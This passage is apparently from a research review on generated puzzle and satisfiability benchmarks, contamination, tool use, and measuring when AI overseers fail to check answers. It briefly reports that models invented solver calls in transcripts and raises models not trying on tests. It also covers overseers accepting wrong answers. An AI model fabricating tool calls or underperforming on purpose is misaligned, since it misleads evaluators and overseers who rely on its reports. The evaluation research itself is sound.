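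Solution length also predicts failure poorly across puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, but almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of river crossing in training.

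### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments measured the test's format more than the models' reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits a twelve-disk solution but not a thirteen-disk one. The models failed on puzzles well below that size, which Lawsen attributes to their cutting long answers short. In one transcript from an independent rerun, a model described the pattern and then stopped to keep its answer from getting too long.

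Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models had learned the method but weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because the program is a standard exercise that was almost certainly in their training data.

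In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made wrong moves long before they ran out of space. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves. An illegal move that early is an error even if the model later stops for some other reason. They also ran R1 with random sampling turned off, and it failed at the same puzzle sizes or smaller ones. They dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks.

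Lawsen's other objection was correct. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original experiment included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised version leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, where solutions exist.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the output limit from affecting the Tower of Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position already reached. The model still began to struggle at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, failing from four disks upward, often because they moved disks back and forth without making progress.

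Size hardly mattered on solvable river-crossing puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take nearly 200 crossings. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The rules of the puzzle explain much of this. With a boat for four, two actors can cross with their agents, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so no search is needed. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross, and few sequences of crossings work. A model failed where the constraints were tightest, as a backtracking solver would be expected to. Solver hardness may therefore matter for some models on some puzzles, although Verma found no sign of it in verdicts on small formulas.

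### Uneven errors and newer models

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the corresponding numbers. The whole task consists of repeating two simple steps, looking up a word and adding its number, so the only difficulty is doing this many times.

The longest list that a model could handle with at least 80% accuracy ranged from 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,176 for GPT-5, with Grok 4 at 384 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 432. If one mistake makes the sum wrong, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per word and Gemini's to about 99.8%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between these two models, even though GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long.

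Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step isn't constant. When models answered over many turns without writing out their reasoning, they made mistakes more often as the task went on, and earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models. For models where they do, the simple formula overestimates accuracy on long tasks.

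The most recent of these reruns, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026), tested GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, along with two open-weight reasoning models, on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle. In the checkers puzzle, n red and n blue pieces have to swap ends of a row by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other color, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The prompt included the best strategy, and one version of the test used a fresh prompt for each move.

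On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step, at most 8% with up to twelve disks. Asking several times and taking the most common answer works well against errors like these. On checkers, the models made almost no errors on nearly all the steps, but on a few steps they were wrong more than half the time. Asking repeatedly doesn't help on those steps because the most common answer is usually wrong.

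These two patterns can produce the same overall score, so you can't identify the pattern from the score alone. With 13 pieces of each color, the puzzle takes 195 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time solves it about 40% of the time, and so does a model that always gets the first 194 moves right but gets the last one right 40% of the time. The $p^t$ formula describes only the first model.

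Pushkin and Abbé found that when models made mistakes, they had usually chosen the right move but then miscopied the row. The hard steps weren't logically hard, and they differed from model to model. In long runs of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red piece and GPT-5.2 to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help, as each disk in their Tower of Hanoi prompts already had its own number, but they didn't test this.

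The models got much further when the experimenters had them predict eight moves at a time and combined the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces per color, whereas it had solved none when predicting one move at a time. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces per color, which take 323 moves. The earlier collapse therefore depended on how the experimenters organized the work as well as on the model.

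All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but it is hard to work out why newer models fail too.

### Controls that a generator needs

Satisfiability avoids part of the problem with the Tower of Hanoi, because its answers stay short however long the search is. A solution to a formula with 100 variables is a list of 100 values. A model can still run out of tokens while reasoning, but not because the answer is too long to write out.

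To test whether solver hardness matters, a tester should compare formulas with the same number of variables and clauses and the same clause lengths. One way is to generate thousands of random formulas at one size and density, run a solver on all of them, and test models on the formulas that produced the most and fewest conflicts. SAT and UNSAT formulas need separate comparisons, since UNSAT ones usually take the solver more work. Among the SAT formulas, it would also help to match the number of solutions. Padding the shorter formulas with irrelevant clauses is a poor way to match length, because Es-sebbani and colleagues found that such clauses lower accuracy by themselves.

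Each formula should appear in several versions with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled. Comparing a model's answers across versions shows whether they depend on variable names or clause order. Averaging the solver's conflict counts over the same versions reduces the effect of luck in a single run. The statistics should count all versions of a formula as one item.

SAT answers should include an assignment. UNSAT answers have no equally short proof in general, so a generator needs to supply SAT formulas that look the same as the UNSAT ones. Tseitin formulas make this easy, because changing the requirement at one node from odd to even, or the reverse, makes the formula satisfiable without changing its graph or the number and lengths of its clauses. An expander formula with 18 variables then has 128 solutions among 262,144 assignments, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2,000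 attempts. Scoring both members of each pair, as the Accurate Differentiation Rate does, would also remove the reward for always answering "UNSAT", which remains in Verma's two main families. The solver's work on the satisfiable versions would need to be measured separately, because the theorems about long refutations apply only to the UNSAT ones.

Finally, at the sizes tested, the hard formulas should take the solver many times as much work as the easy ones, and the model should do clearly better than guessing on at least the easy ones. Neither condition held in Verma's tests on the Tseitin formulas. A stronger model that can handle 60 variables could be tested at that size, where the hard formulas take the solver 51 times as much work as the easy ones.

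## Contamination, training on the generator and access to solvers

A generated test can overstate a model's reasoning if the model has already seen the puzzles or similar ones. Instance contamination means the model has seen the test items themselves. Family contamination means it has trained on other items from the same generator or problem type. Generating new puzzles nearly eliminates instance contamination, but family contamination remains a problem because developers now train models on the same kinds of generators. A model that can run code may not need to reason through a puzzle, because it can use a program to search for the answer.

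### Counting the possible formulas

With 20 variables, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them and eight ways to place the negations, which makes 9,120 possible clauses. A formula near the satisfiability threshold has about 85 clauses. If clause order counts, there are $9{,}120^{85}$, or about 10^336, such formulas.

Many of these are the same puzzle written differently. The clauses can come in about 10^128 orders, and renaming variables or swapping true and false for some of them gives up to 10^24 further versions of each ordering. Counting all these versions as one puzzle still leaves more than 10^183 different puzzles. If a model had trained on a trillion formulas of this size, the chance that a new one matched any of them, even written differently, would be below 10^-171.

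The argument is much weaker for tiny formulas. Five variables allow only 80 clauses and about 24 million sets of five different clauses. If formulas that differ only by renaming and swapping count as the same, roughly 7,000 puzzles remain, and a training set of a few thousand formulas would cover a sizable share of them.

*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could look up the answers to generated puzzles. Web search raised GPT-5's score on MATH500, a fixed set of mathematics questions, from 78.2% to 94.6%. On the paper's hardest generated puzzles, it raised the score only from 50.3% to 51.8%.

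### What can still leak

A generator derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 for all their main results and published the code, so anyone can regenerate the test. A developer who happened to build training data with that seed and the same settings would include the test items, however many other puzzles were possible. To support their guarantee against contamination, Srivastava and colleagues also count more than 10^15 combinations of settings and seeds per task, but different seeds can produce the same small puzzle.

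Published test sets, like any fixed test, can end up in a model's training data. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) released a generator and the 140 pairs of formulas they used to compare models.

A generator's wording can also leak into training data. In SATQuest's story version, a chef bakes crunchy or chewy cookies for a group of friends, and the names come from small fixed lists. A model trained on these stories has already learned to turn them into clauses, while other models have to work this out during the test.

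A model can also learn patterns specific to the generator. If every training puzzle has a solution, the model never needs to consider that none exists. If the generator plants a solution by discarding the clauses that solution violates, each variable tends to appear more often in the form, plain or negated, that matches the solution. Training may then reward a model for counting these forms instead of searching.

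Testers can avoid most of these leaks by choosing a secret seed for each test, publishing it afterwards and varying the wording. Detecting contamination later is unreliable. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most detection methods did little better than chance on reasoning models that had trained on test questions with worked reasoning. It also found that these models became more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

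### Models trained on generated puzzles

Generators suit a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a puzzle, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The generator supplies unlimited puzzles, and nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without special reasoning training, on SATQuest problems with 3 to 8 variables. SATQuest generates pairs of nearly identical formulas, one unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and one satisfiable (SAT). It makes the SAT formula by reversing signs in the UNSAT one until a solution appears. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, checked with solver software, and up to 0.1 more for good formatting.

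Before training, the model found valid assignments for 18% of the satisfiable test formulas in mathematical notation. Training on that task raised its accuracy on the test set, which has formulas with up to 16 variables. The gain therefore extended to larger formulas than those in its training data. Zhao and colleagues present the scores after training only as curves.

The gain barely carried over to the cookie stories or to the standard input format for solvers, in which "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes "1 -2 3 0". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to one style of reasoning. Training on the harder task of satisfying as many clauses as possible also helped the model find complete solutions, but the reverse wasn't true.

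In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on increasingly difficult formulas that all had solutions. The program moved to harder settings whenever the smaller model solved more than half of a fresh set, or the larger one more than three quarters. Their difficulty score rises steadily with the number of clauses instead of peaking at the satisfiability threshold, because they doubt that a formula's hardness for solvers reflects its hardness for a language model.

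In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 generators for training, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and games. They argue that generating new instances removes concerns about memorization. That holds for individual puzzles, but a library built for training also makes family contamination more common. *RLVE* (2025) has 400 generators. Its stated aim is to teach models the reasoning behind a task such as sorting, since an ordinary program already sorts better than they do.

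The table compares scores before and after training. For SATURN's harder formulas, a model succeeded if any of three attempts was right.

| Training puzzles | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATURN | 1.5B | Harder formulas | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| SATURN | 7B | Harder formulas | 36.1% | 64.2% |
| SATURN | 1.5B | Mathematics, science and code | 43.4% | 48.2% |
| SATURN | 7B | Mathematics, science and code | 61.7% | 63.4% |
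| Reasoning Gym | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Reasoning Gym | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Reasoning Gym | Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Reasoning Gym | Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| BeyondBench | Qwen2.5-7B | New puzzles, same generators | 36.1% | 57.4% |

The last row reports a direct test of family contamination. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on 66,000 puzzles from one seed and tested the models on puzzles from another. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times its size and scored 53.4% without training on the puzzles.

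Srivastava and colleagues found that their trained models gained only 10 to 15 points on the hardest group of puzzles, compared with 27 to 38 on the others. They take the smaller gains as evidence that the benchmark resists contamination. But the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored only 16.4% on the hardest group, so a 10-point gain would raise its score by about 60%. A tester who didn't know about the training would badly misjudge how this model compares with others.

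### A better reasoner or a practiced one

A model that improves after such training may have learned to reason better, or it may only have become practiced at one kind of puzzle. Nwadike and colleagues give an example of such practice from school mathematics. A model that has seen three similar questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by completing a familiar pattern. By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general method from similar problems as genuine algorithmic learning, which is what they want to measure.

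The gains outside the training puzzles are evidence that reasoning improved. SATURN's smaller model did better on mathematics after training on formulas that contain no mathematics beyond logic. Its average score also rose above the 44.9% reached by a copy trained on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In Reasoning Gym, training on algorithmic puzzles raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%.

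These gains are uneven, and some are small. On AIME, a mathematics competition, SATURN's smaller model improved from 21.6% to 28.3%, or four more problems out of 60, while the larger model solved one fewer. A third round of training lowered the smaller model's overall average to 46.9%, though it raised the larger one's to 64.8%. In Reasoning Gym, Qwen's and Llama's gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were within the margin of error. On the harder MATH test, Qwen gained almost ten points but Llama only about one. Training on algebra or games also lowered Qwen's score on a set of visual pattern puzzles by about two points.

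Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. On SATURN's easiest formulas, with five variables and five clauses, a random assignment succeeds about half the time. Before training, the smaller model solved only 36.7% of them on a single attempt, so it probably lost points on something other than search. After training, it solved 70.3%. Liu and colleagues penalized answers in the wrong format, so training would have corrected formatting errors too. Stojanovski and colleagues likewise attribute part of the early rise in reward to formatting.

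Held-out families would help separate these explanations. A tester could train a model on 3-SAT and then give it a series of tests that resemble the training less and less:

- **Larger formulas from the same generator.** Success means that the model hasn't just memorized small cases.
- **The same formulas in a new notation.** Success means that the skill isn't tied to one way of writing the puzzle. SATQuest's model largely failed this test.
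- **Another problem that needs search, such as graph coloring.** Success suggests that the model has learned something general about trying options and backing up.

The experiment also needs a control model, trained for just as long on puzzles that have the same answer format but require little search. If both models improve equally on graph coloring, the gain probably comes from formatting or longer answers. Reasoning Gym's tests on held-out tasks are a start, but each run used only 50 problems, so the two-point gain on its cognition puzzles amounts to one problem per run.

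Outside testers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and with hundreds of generators public, there are few well-known puzzle families they can safely assume it hasn't seen. Testers can invent a family, keep it private until the test is over, and compare the model's results on it with those on a familiar family. If a new model can handle twice as many 3-SAT variables as its predecessor but does no better on the private family, the gain is more likely to come from practice on 3-SAT than from better general reasoning.

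### BeyondBench's scores

BeyondBench has 44 tasks. The 29 easy ones include sorting and averages, the 5 medium ones involve number sequences, and the 10 hard ones include satisfiability, graph coloring and Sudoku. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, 85 of them with open weights. Most models answered 1,000 puzzles per variation, while proprietary ones answered 100 per task.

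Scoring accounts for token limits, which addresses part of Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi tests. The program estimates the tokens needed for the prompt and the shortest solution, adds an allowance of 15% of the model's limit, and shrinks the puzzle until the total fits within that limit. At 12 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes 3,060 tokens and a ten-disk one 12,276. These figures exclude the model's reasoning, so a model can still run out of tokens. The program therefore counts the tokens in each response and flags those that came close to the limit.

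Shrinking puzzles could also give models with shorter limits easier problems. Srivastava and colleagues state that every model saw identical problems, but this can be true only if each puzzle was shrunk for all models or for none. Testers should report the puzzle sizes each model received.

In the main results, Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.8% on the easy group, 46.5% on the medium group and 27.2% on the hard group. GPT-5 scored 97.3%, 81.7% and 71.7%. More recent models perform much better than these.

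Srivastava and colleagues label the hard group NP-complete, but it includes the Tower of Hanoi, which needs no search, and a matrix multiplication task that a standard method solves in polynomial time. Larger puzzles weren't always harder for models. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, the open-weight model GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

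The comparison between GPT-5 and open-weight models is misleading because GPT-5 had access to tools. It scored 12 points higher on the hard group than the best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 59.4%. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.3%, about nine points below GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is unclear, since it scored 56.2% in the main results but 42.1% without tools in a separate comparison.

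### Ordinary solvers on formulas that fit in a prompt

Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems for NPPC partly so that access to tools wouldn't invalidate the test. They argue that a model that can run code can solve any problem in P by writing a standard algorithm, while NP-complete problems remain intractable even with specialized tools. But NP-completeness concerns how solving time grows with problem size in the worst case, and the formulas in these tests are small.

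| Test | Largest formulas | Possible assignments | Work for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondBench | 8 variables | 256 | Try them all |
| SATQuest | 16 variables | 65,536 | Try them all |
| Zhang and colleagues, density test | 75 variables | 4 × 10^22 | About 15 branch points near the threshold |
| NPPC | 80 variables, density 1 | 10^24 | Almost no search |

The BeyondBench row gives the benchmark's stated range, although one of its examples has 12 variables. The figure of 15 branch points comes from scaling Crawford and Auton's measurements down to 75 variables. A cruder solver would need more branch points, but a short backtracking program could still do the search. Tools therefore make the search trivial on the formulas these researchers used.

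Much larger formulas also fit in a prompt. A random formula near the threshold with 400 variables has about 1,700 clauses, which is perhaps 17,000 tokens at ten tokens per clause. A 700-variable UNSAT formula took 25 days to solve in 2003. Scaling that down at the same rate gives about 50 seconds for 400 variables, and present-day solvers and computers should need less.

Yang and colleagues' argument does apply to UNSAT formulas with 700 or more variables. A 700-variable formula has about 3,000 clauses and would take around 30,000 tokens, fewer than some of NPPC's prompts. But NPPC uses only instances that have solutions, and local search finds solutions to large random 3-SAT formulas up to a density of about 4.2 clauses per variable. To stay hard for models with access to solvers, NPPC would need large instances with well-hidden solutions, such as deceptively planted formulas or graphs with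 a planted five-coloring and an average of about 13.5 neighbors per node.

### Scores with and without tools

Srivastava and colleagues compared models with no tools, with a Python environment that had only the standard library, and with a calculator, code and web search together. These are the results on the hard group:

| Model | No tools | Code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
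| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.6% | 41.8% | 45.2% |

GPT-5 led GPT-5-nano by 28 points without tools but by only two points with all tools, so a tester who looked only at the scores with tools would conclude that the two models were about equally able.

Letting GPT-5 run code raised its score on satisfiability from 41.2% to 68.9%, and on graph coloring from 52.4% to 71.2%. Srivastava and colleagues take such scores as evidence that the tasks stay challenging even with tools. But a program can solve a satisfiability problem with eight variables by trying at most 256 assignments, so GPT-5 must have lost points on these problems for reasons other than the difficulty of the search, such as not running code, miscopying a clause or misreading the output.

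Their figures on tool use support this explanation. Across the tasks, GPT-5 called tools successfully 94.2% of the time, chose the right one 89.1% of the time, wrote correct code 91.3% of the time and interpreted the result correctly 88.7% of the time. If these steps fail independently, all four succeed about 68% of the time, which is close to the score on satisfiability. Qwen2.5-3B called tools successfully only 41.2% of the time, so a weak model may gain little from access to tools.

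A score without tools measures how much search a model can do in its own text before it loses track. If the model has tools, the score measures whether it can turn a puzzle into a program, run it and read the result. That ability may matter more in practical work, where people have little reason to forbid a solver. But a score with tools doesn't reveal a limit of reasoning, because adding variables hardly affects it until the solver slows down.

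Testers therefore need to know whether a model used tools. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that some proprietary models use them internally. A transcript isn't enough to tell, since Zhao and colleagues found that models facing very complex formulas often made up solver calls. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers with no tools connected, or ask the provider for a log of every call. Even then, a measured limit reflects the model's ability only if the model is trying to solve the puzzles.

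## Measuring the point where an overseer can no longer check answers

A generator can test an overseer much as it tests a solver. The experimenter generates an instance whose answer they know, then shows it to the overseer with a proposed answer that is either right or wrong. The overseer accepts or rejects the proposal without seeing the answer key. Repeating this at several sizes gives a curve for each of two rates. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

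Hiding the answer key can make a model a much less reliable grader. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 grade answers to mathematics problems and compared its grades with those of a reliable rule-based program, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.98 when it was given the reference answer and 0.72 when it was not.

### Reading the two curves

If T and F are equal, an acceptance carries no information about whether the answer is right. The difference T − F measures how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones, while the ratio T/F is the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right. The two measures can rank overseers differently. An overseer with T = 10% and F = 0.1% rejects at least 90% of answers, but an acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 100. An overseer with T = 99% and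 F = 50% has a much larger difference, but its acceptance only roughly doubles those odds.

A tester therefore has to choose what counts as failure. It could be the size at which T − F drops below, say, 10 percentage points, or the size at which too few of the accepted answers are right, which also depends on the solver. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers at each size, the 95% margin of error on T − F is at most about 10 points. If the curve stays flat and then falls, the tester can use segmented regression, which fits separate lines on either side of a breakpoint, and calculate an error range for the breakpoint. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* suggests this method for accuracy curves.

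### Harder to check but no harder to solve

Larger instances are usually harder both to solve and to check. To study checking separately, the tester can keep the instance fixed and vary the wrong answer that the overseer has to check.

A random assignment violates about one clause in eight, or 107 of the 854 clauses in a 200-variable formula near the satisfiability threshold. An overseer who spot-checks 100 clauses will miss every violation less than twice in a million attempts. But the tester can take a satisfying assignment and flip a variable that exactly one clause depends on, so that only that clause is violated. The same spot check then misses the violation 88% of the time. It misses every violation 54% of the time when five clauses are violated, and 8% of the time when 20 are. The formula is equally hard to solve in every case because it doesn't change.

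The shape of the curves depends on how the overseer goes wrong. Suppose a thorough reader checks every clause but wrongly sees a violation in one satisfied clause per thousand and overlooks a real violation 5% of the time. A skimmer makes no such mistakes but checks only 100 clauses. If each wrong answer violates one clause, their rates are:

| Clauses | Thorough reader: T | Thorough reader: F | Skimmer: T | Skimmer: F |
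|---|---|---|---|---|
| 427 | 65% | 3% | 100% | 77% |
| 854 | 43% | 2% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,708 | 18% | 1% | 100% | 94% |

As formulas grow, eventually the thorough reader rejects every answer and the skimmer accepts every answer. A tester who measured only false acceptance would conclude that the thorough reader was improving.

Other settings also change only how hard an answer is to check. The tester can pad a refutation with valid but unnecessary lines, which makes an invalid line harder to find, or withhold a certificate, such as the list of loops used to build a planted spin-glass problem. Sparse formulas can grow to hundreds of clauses and remain trivial for a classical solver. But they get harder for language models as they grow, so the tester should also measure the solving model's success on them.

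### When accepted answers get worse and the overseer does not

Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at every size. If the solver is right with probability s, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{sT}{sT + (1-s)F}.$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use this formula to predict how much a solver gains from a checker. They define the gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's own accuracy. For the overseer above, the formula gives:

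| Solver is right | Overseer accepts | Accepted answers that are right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 25% | 30% | 75% | 50 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 40 |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 7 |

If an overseer accepts a tenth of wrong answers and the solver is right 90% of the time, an accepted answer is almost certainly right. When harder instances reduce the solver's accuracy to 10%, wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one, so about half of accepted answers are wrong, even though the overseer is as good as before.

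The gain from checking is largest when the solver is right 25% of the time, but a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong at that point. So a large gain doesn't mean the accepted answers are safe to use.

Letting the solver retry until the overseer accepts an answer doesn't remove the problem. Lu and colleagues note that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the share in the formula. If the solver is right 10% of the time, an overseer with T = 90% needs an F of about 0.1% for accepted answers to be 99% right. To show that F is that low, the overseer has to check about 3,000 wrong answers without accepting any. That test is easy to run with a generator and a model as the overseer, but hardly possible with a person.

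The same arithmetic can warn of low solver accuracy without an answer key. If T and F are known from generated tests, we can calculate the solver's accuracy from the share of answers the overseer accepts. For example, if an overseer with T = 90% and F = 10% accepts only 18% of answers, the solver is right about 10% of the time. This works only if both rates stay the same outside the test, and experiments with real models give reasons to doubt that they do.

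### GPT-4 as a checker

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They generated 100 graphs with 10 to 17 nodes and an average of 24 edges. For each graph they prepared five colorings: a correct one, the correct one with one node changed to match a neighbor, one with more colors than necessary, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had proposed. They then asked GPT-4 whether each coloring was valid and used as few colors as possible.

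GPT-4 accepted 2 of the 100 colorings prepared as correct. Across all 500 colorings, it accepted 5 of the 118 right answers and 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so T was 4% and F was 7%. GPT-4 was no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, even though a false acceptance rate of 7% looks good on its own.

As expected, GPT-4 was less likely to invent edges or colors in its criticism when a coloring violated more constraints, because it had more real errors to name. Its criticism contained no invented edges or colors for 66 of the random colorings, which had about seven violated edges each, and for 24 of the colorings with one altered node, which had about two each.

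The follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added two other kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks into a goal position. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same logic but renames the actions and facts.

| Task | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% |
| Graph coloring | 4% | 7% |
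| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% |

Renaming the actions reduced T from 85% to 3%, even though checking a plan takes the same steps in both versions. GPT-4's ability to check plans therefore depended on familiar wording, which no measure of the work required for checking would have predicted.

Because of these errors, GPT-4 did worse on graph coloring when it corrected itself. It colored 16% of the graphs correctly on its first attempt, but only 2% after checking and revising its own colorings for up to 15 rounds, because it rejected correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. When a simple program did the checking, GPT-4 reached 38%. On Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was a better checker, checking its own plans raised its score from 40% to 55%.

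GPT-4 is now only of historical interest. Later models make far fewer errors on small graphs and, unlike GPT-4, many of them err by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones.

### Harder problems and stronger solvers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the solver and the strength of the overseer, which a test on a single solver can't separate. They had 15 models solve 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning problems, with 64 attempts at each. Every model then judged a selection of every model's answers, balanced between right and wrong where possible. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, so the measured rates are out of date.

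Zhou and colleagues rated a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Harder problems lowered T but had no consistent effect on F. The overseers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the proposed one. On hard problems their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected right answers. Of the false rejections on hard problems, 39% contained a mistake of this kind.

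A generator could show whether an overseer is checking answers or solving the problems again. Checking an assignment for a 400-clause formula takes 400 steps, however hard the formula is to solve. If the number of clauses and the kinds of wrong answer are held fixed, and T still falls on formulas that are harder for the overseer to solve, the overseer is probably solving them again.

The solver's strength mostly affected F, the share of wrong answers the overseer accepted. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers on problems where each had given at least one wrong answer. On mathematics, with Qwen2.5-72B as the overseer, F was 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while strong solvers made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

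Accepted answers from a better solver are therefore not necessarily more reliable. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of the right answers from both solvers, and the weaker solver is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 70%. With the measured values of F, 75% of the weaker solver's accepted answers would be right, compared with 73% of the stronger solver's.

An overseer's accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but leveled off at about 65% on hard ones. Guessing would score 50%.

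In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. F was higher when the overseer's own solutions were more similar to the solver's. An error curve measured with one solver may therefore greatly understate the error rate for another, especially one from the overseer's own model family. Artificial errors may also lead to underestimates, because a randomly flipped variable isn't embedded in a persuasive argument. A tester should plot separate curves for artificial errors and for errors that solvers actually made.

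### Longer answers

Few experiments vary the length of the answer while keeping the task fixed. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) trained small networks to check plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In some planning domains the networks stayed accurate on the longer plans. In one version of a domain called Colors, accuracy fell when the plans got longer or the number of objects grew. Whether an overseer can check longer answers therefore depends on the rules it has to apply as well as on the length.

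Language models can often follow a plan they couldn't have made. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), models either planned a route through a grid with obstacles or predicted where a given series of actions would lead. On series of 26 or more actions, two of the strongest models predicted the final state correctly 77% and 93% of the time, although they couldn't reliably make plans that long. If errors are independent, ten times as many actions would reduce these figures to about 7% and 48%. So an overseer that follows the answer step by step would also have a limit on plan length, but a higher one than the solver's.

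Training can also separate the ability to check answers from the ability to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every node once. The model learned to tell valid cycles from invalid ones without learning to produce them.

### Checking proofs step by step

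Mathematical proofs are closer to the work people want to oversee, since no short program can check a proof written in ordinary language. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps and marked 58% as correct. Twenty-nine models then graded the same steps.

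They report two averages of T and the share of wrong steps rejected. One average drops sharply if either rate is low, and readers can calculate both rates from the two averages. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested on the same steps with a different prompt.

| Overseer | Correct steps accepted (T) | Wrong steps accepted (F) |
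|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

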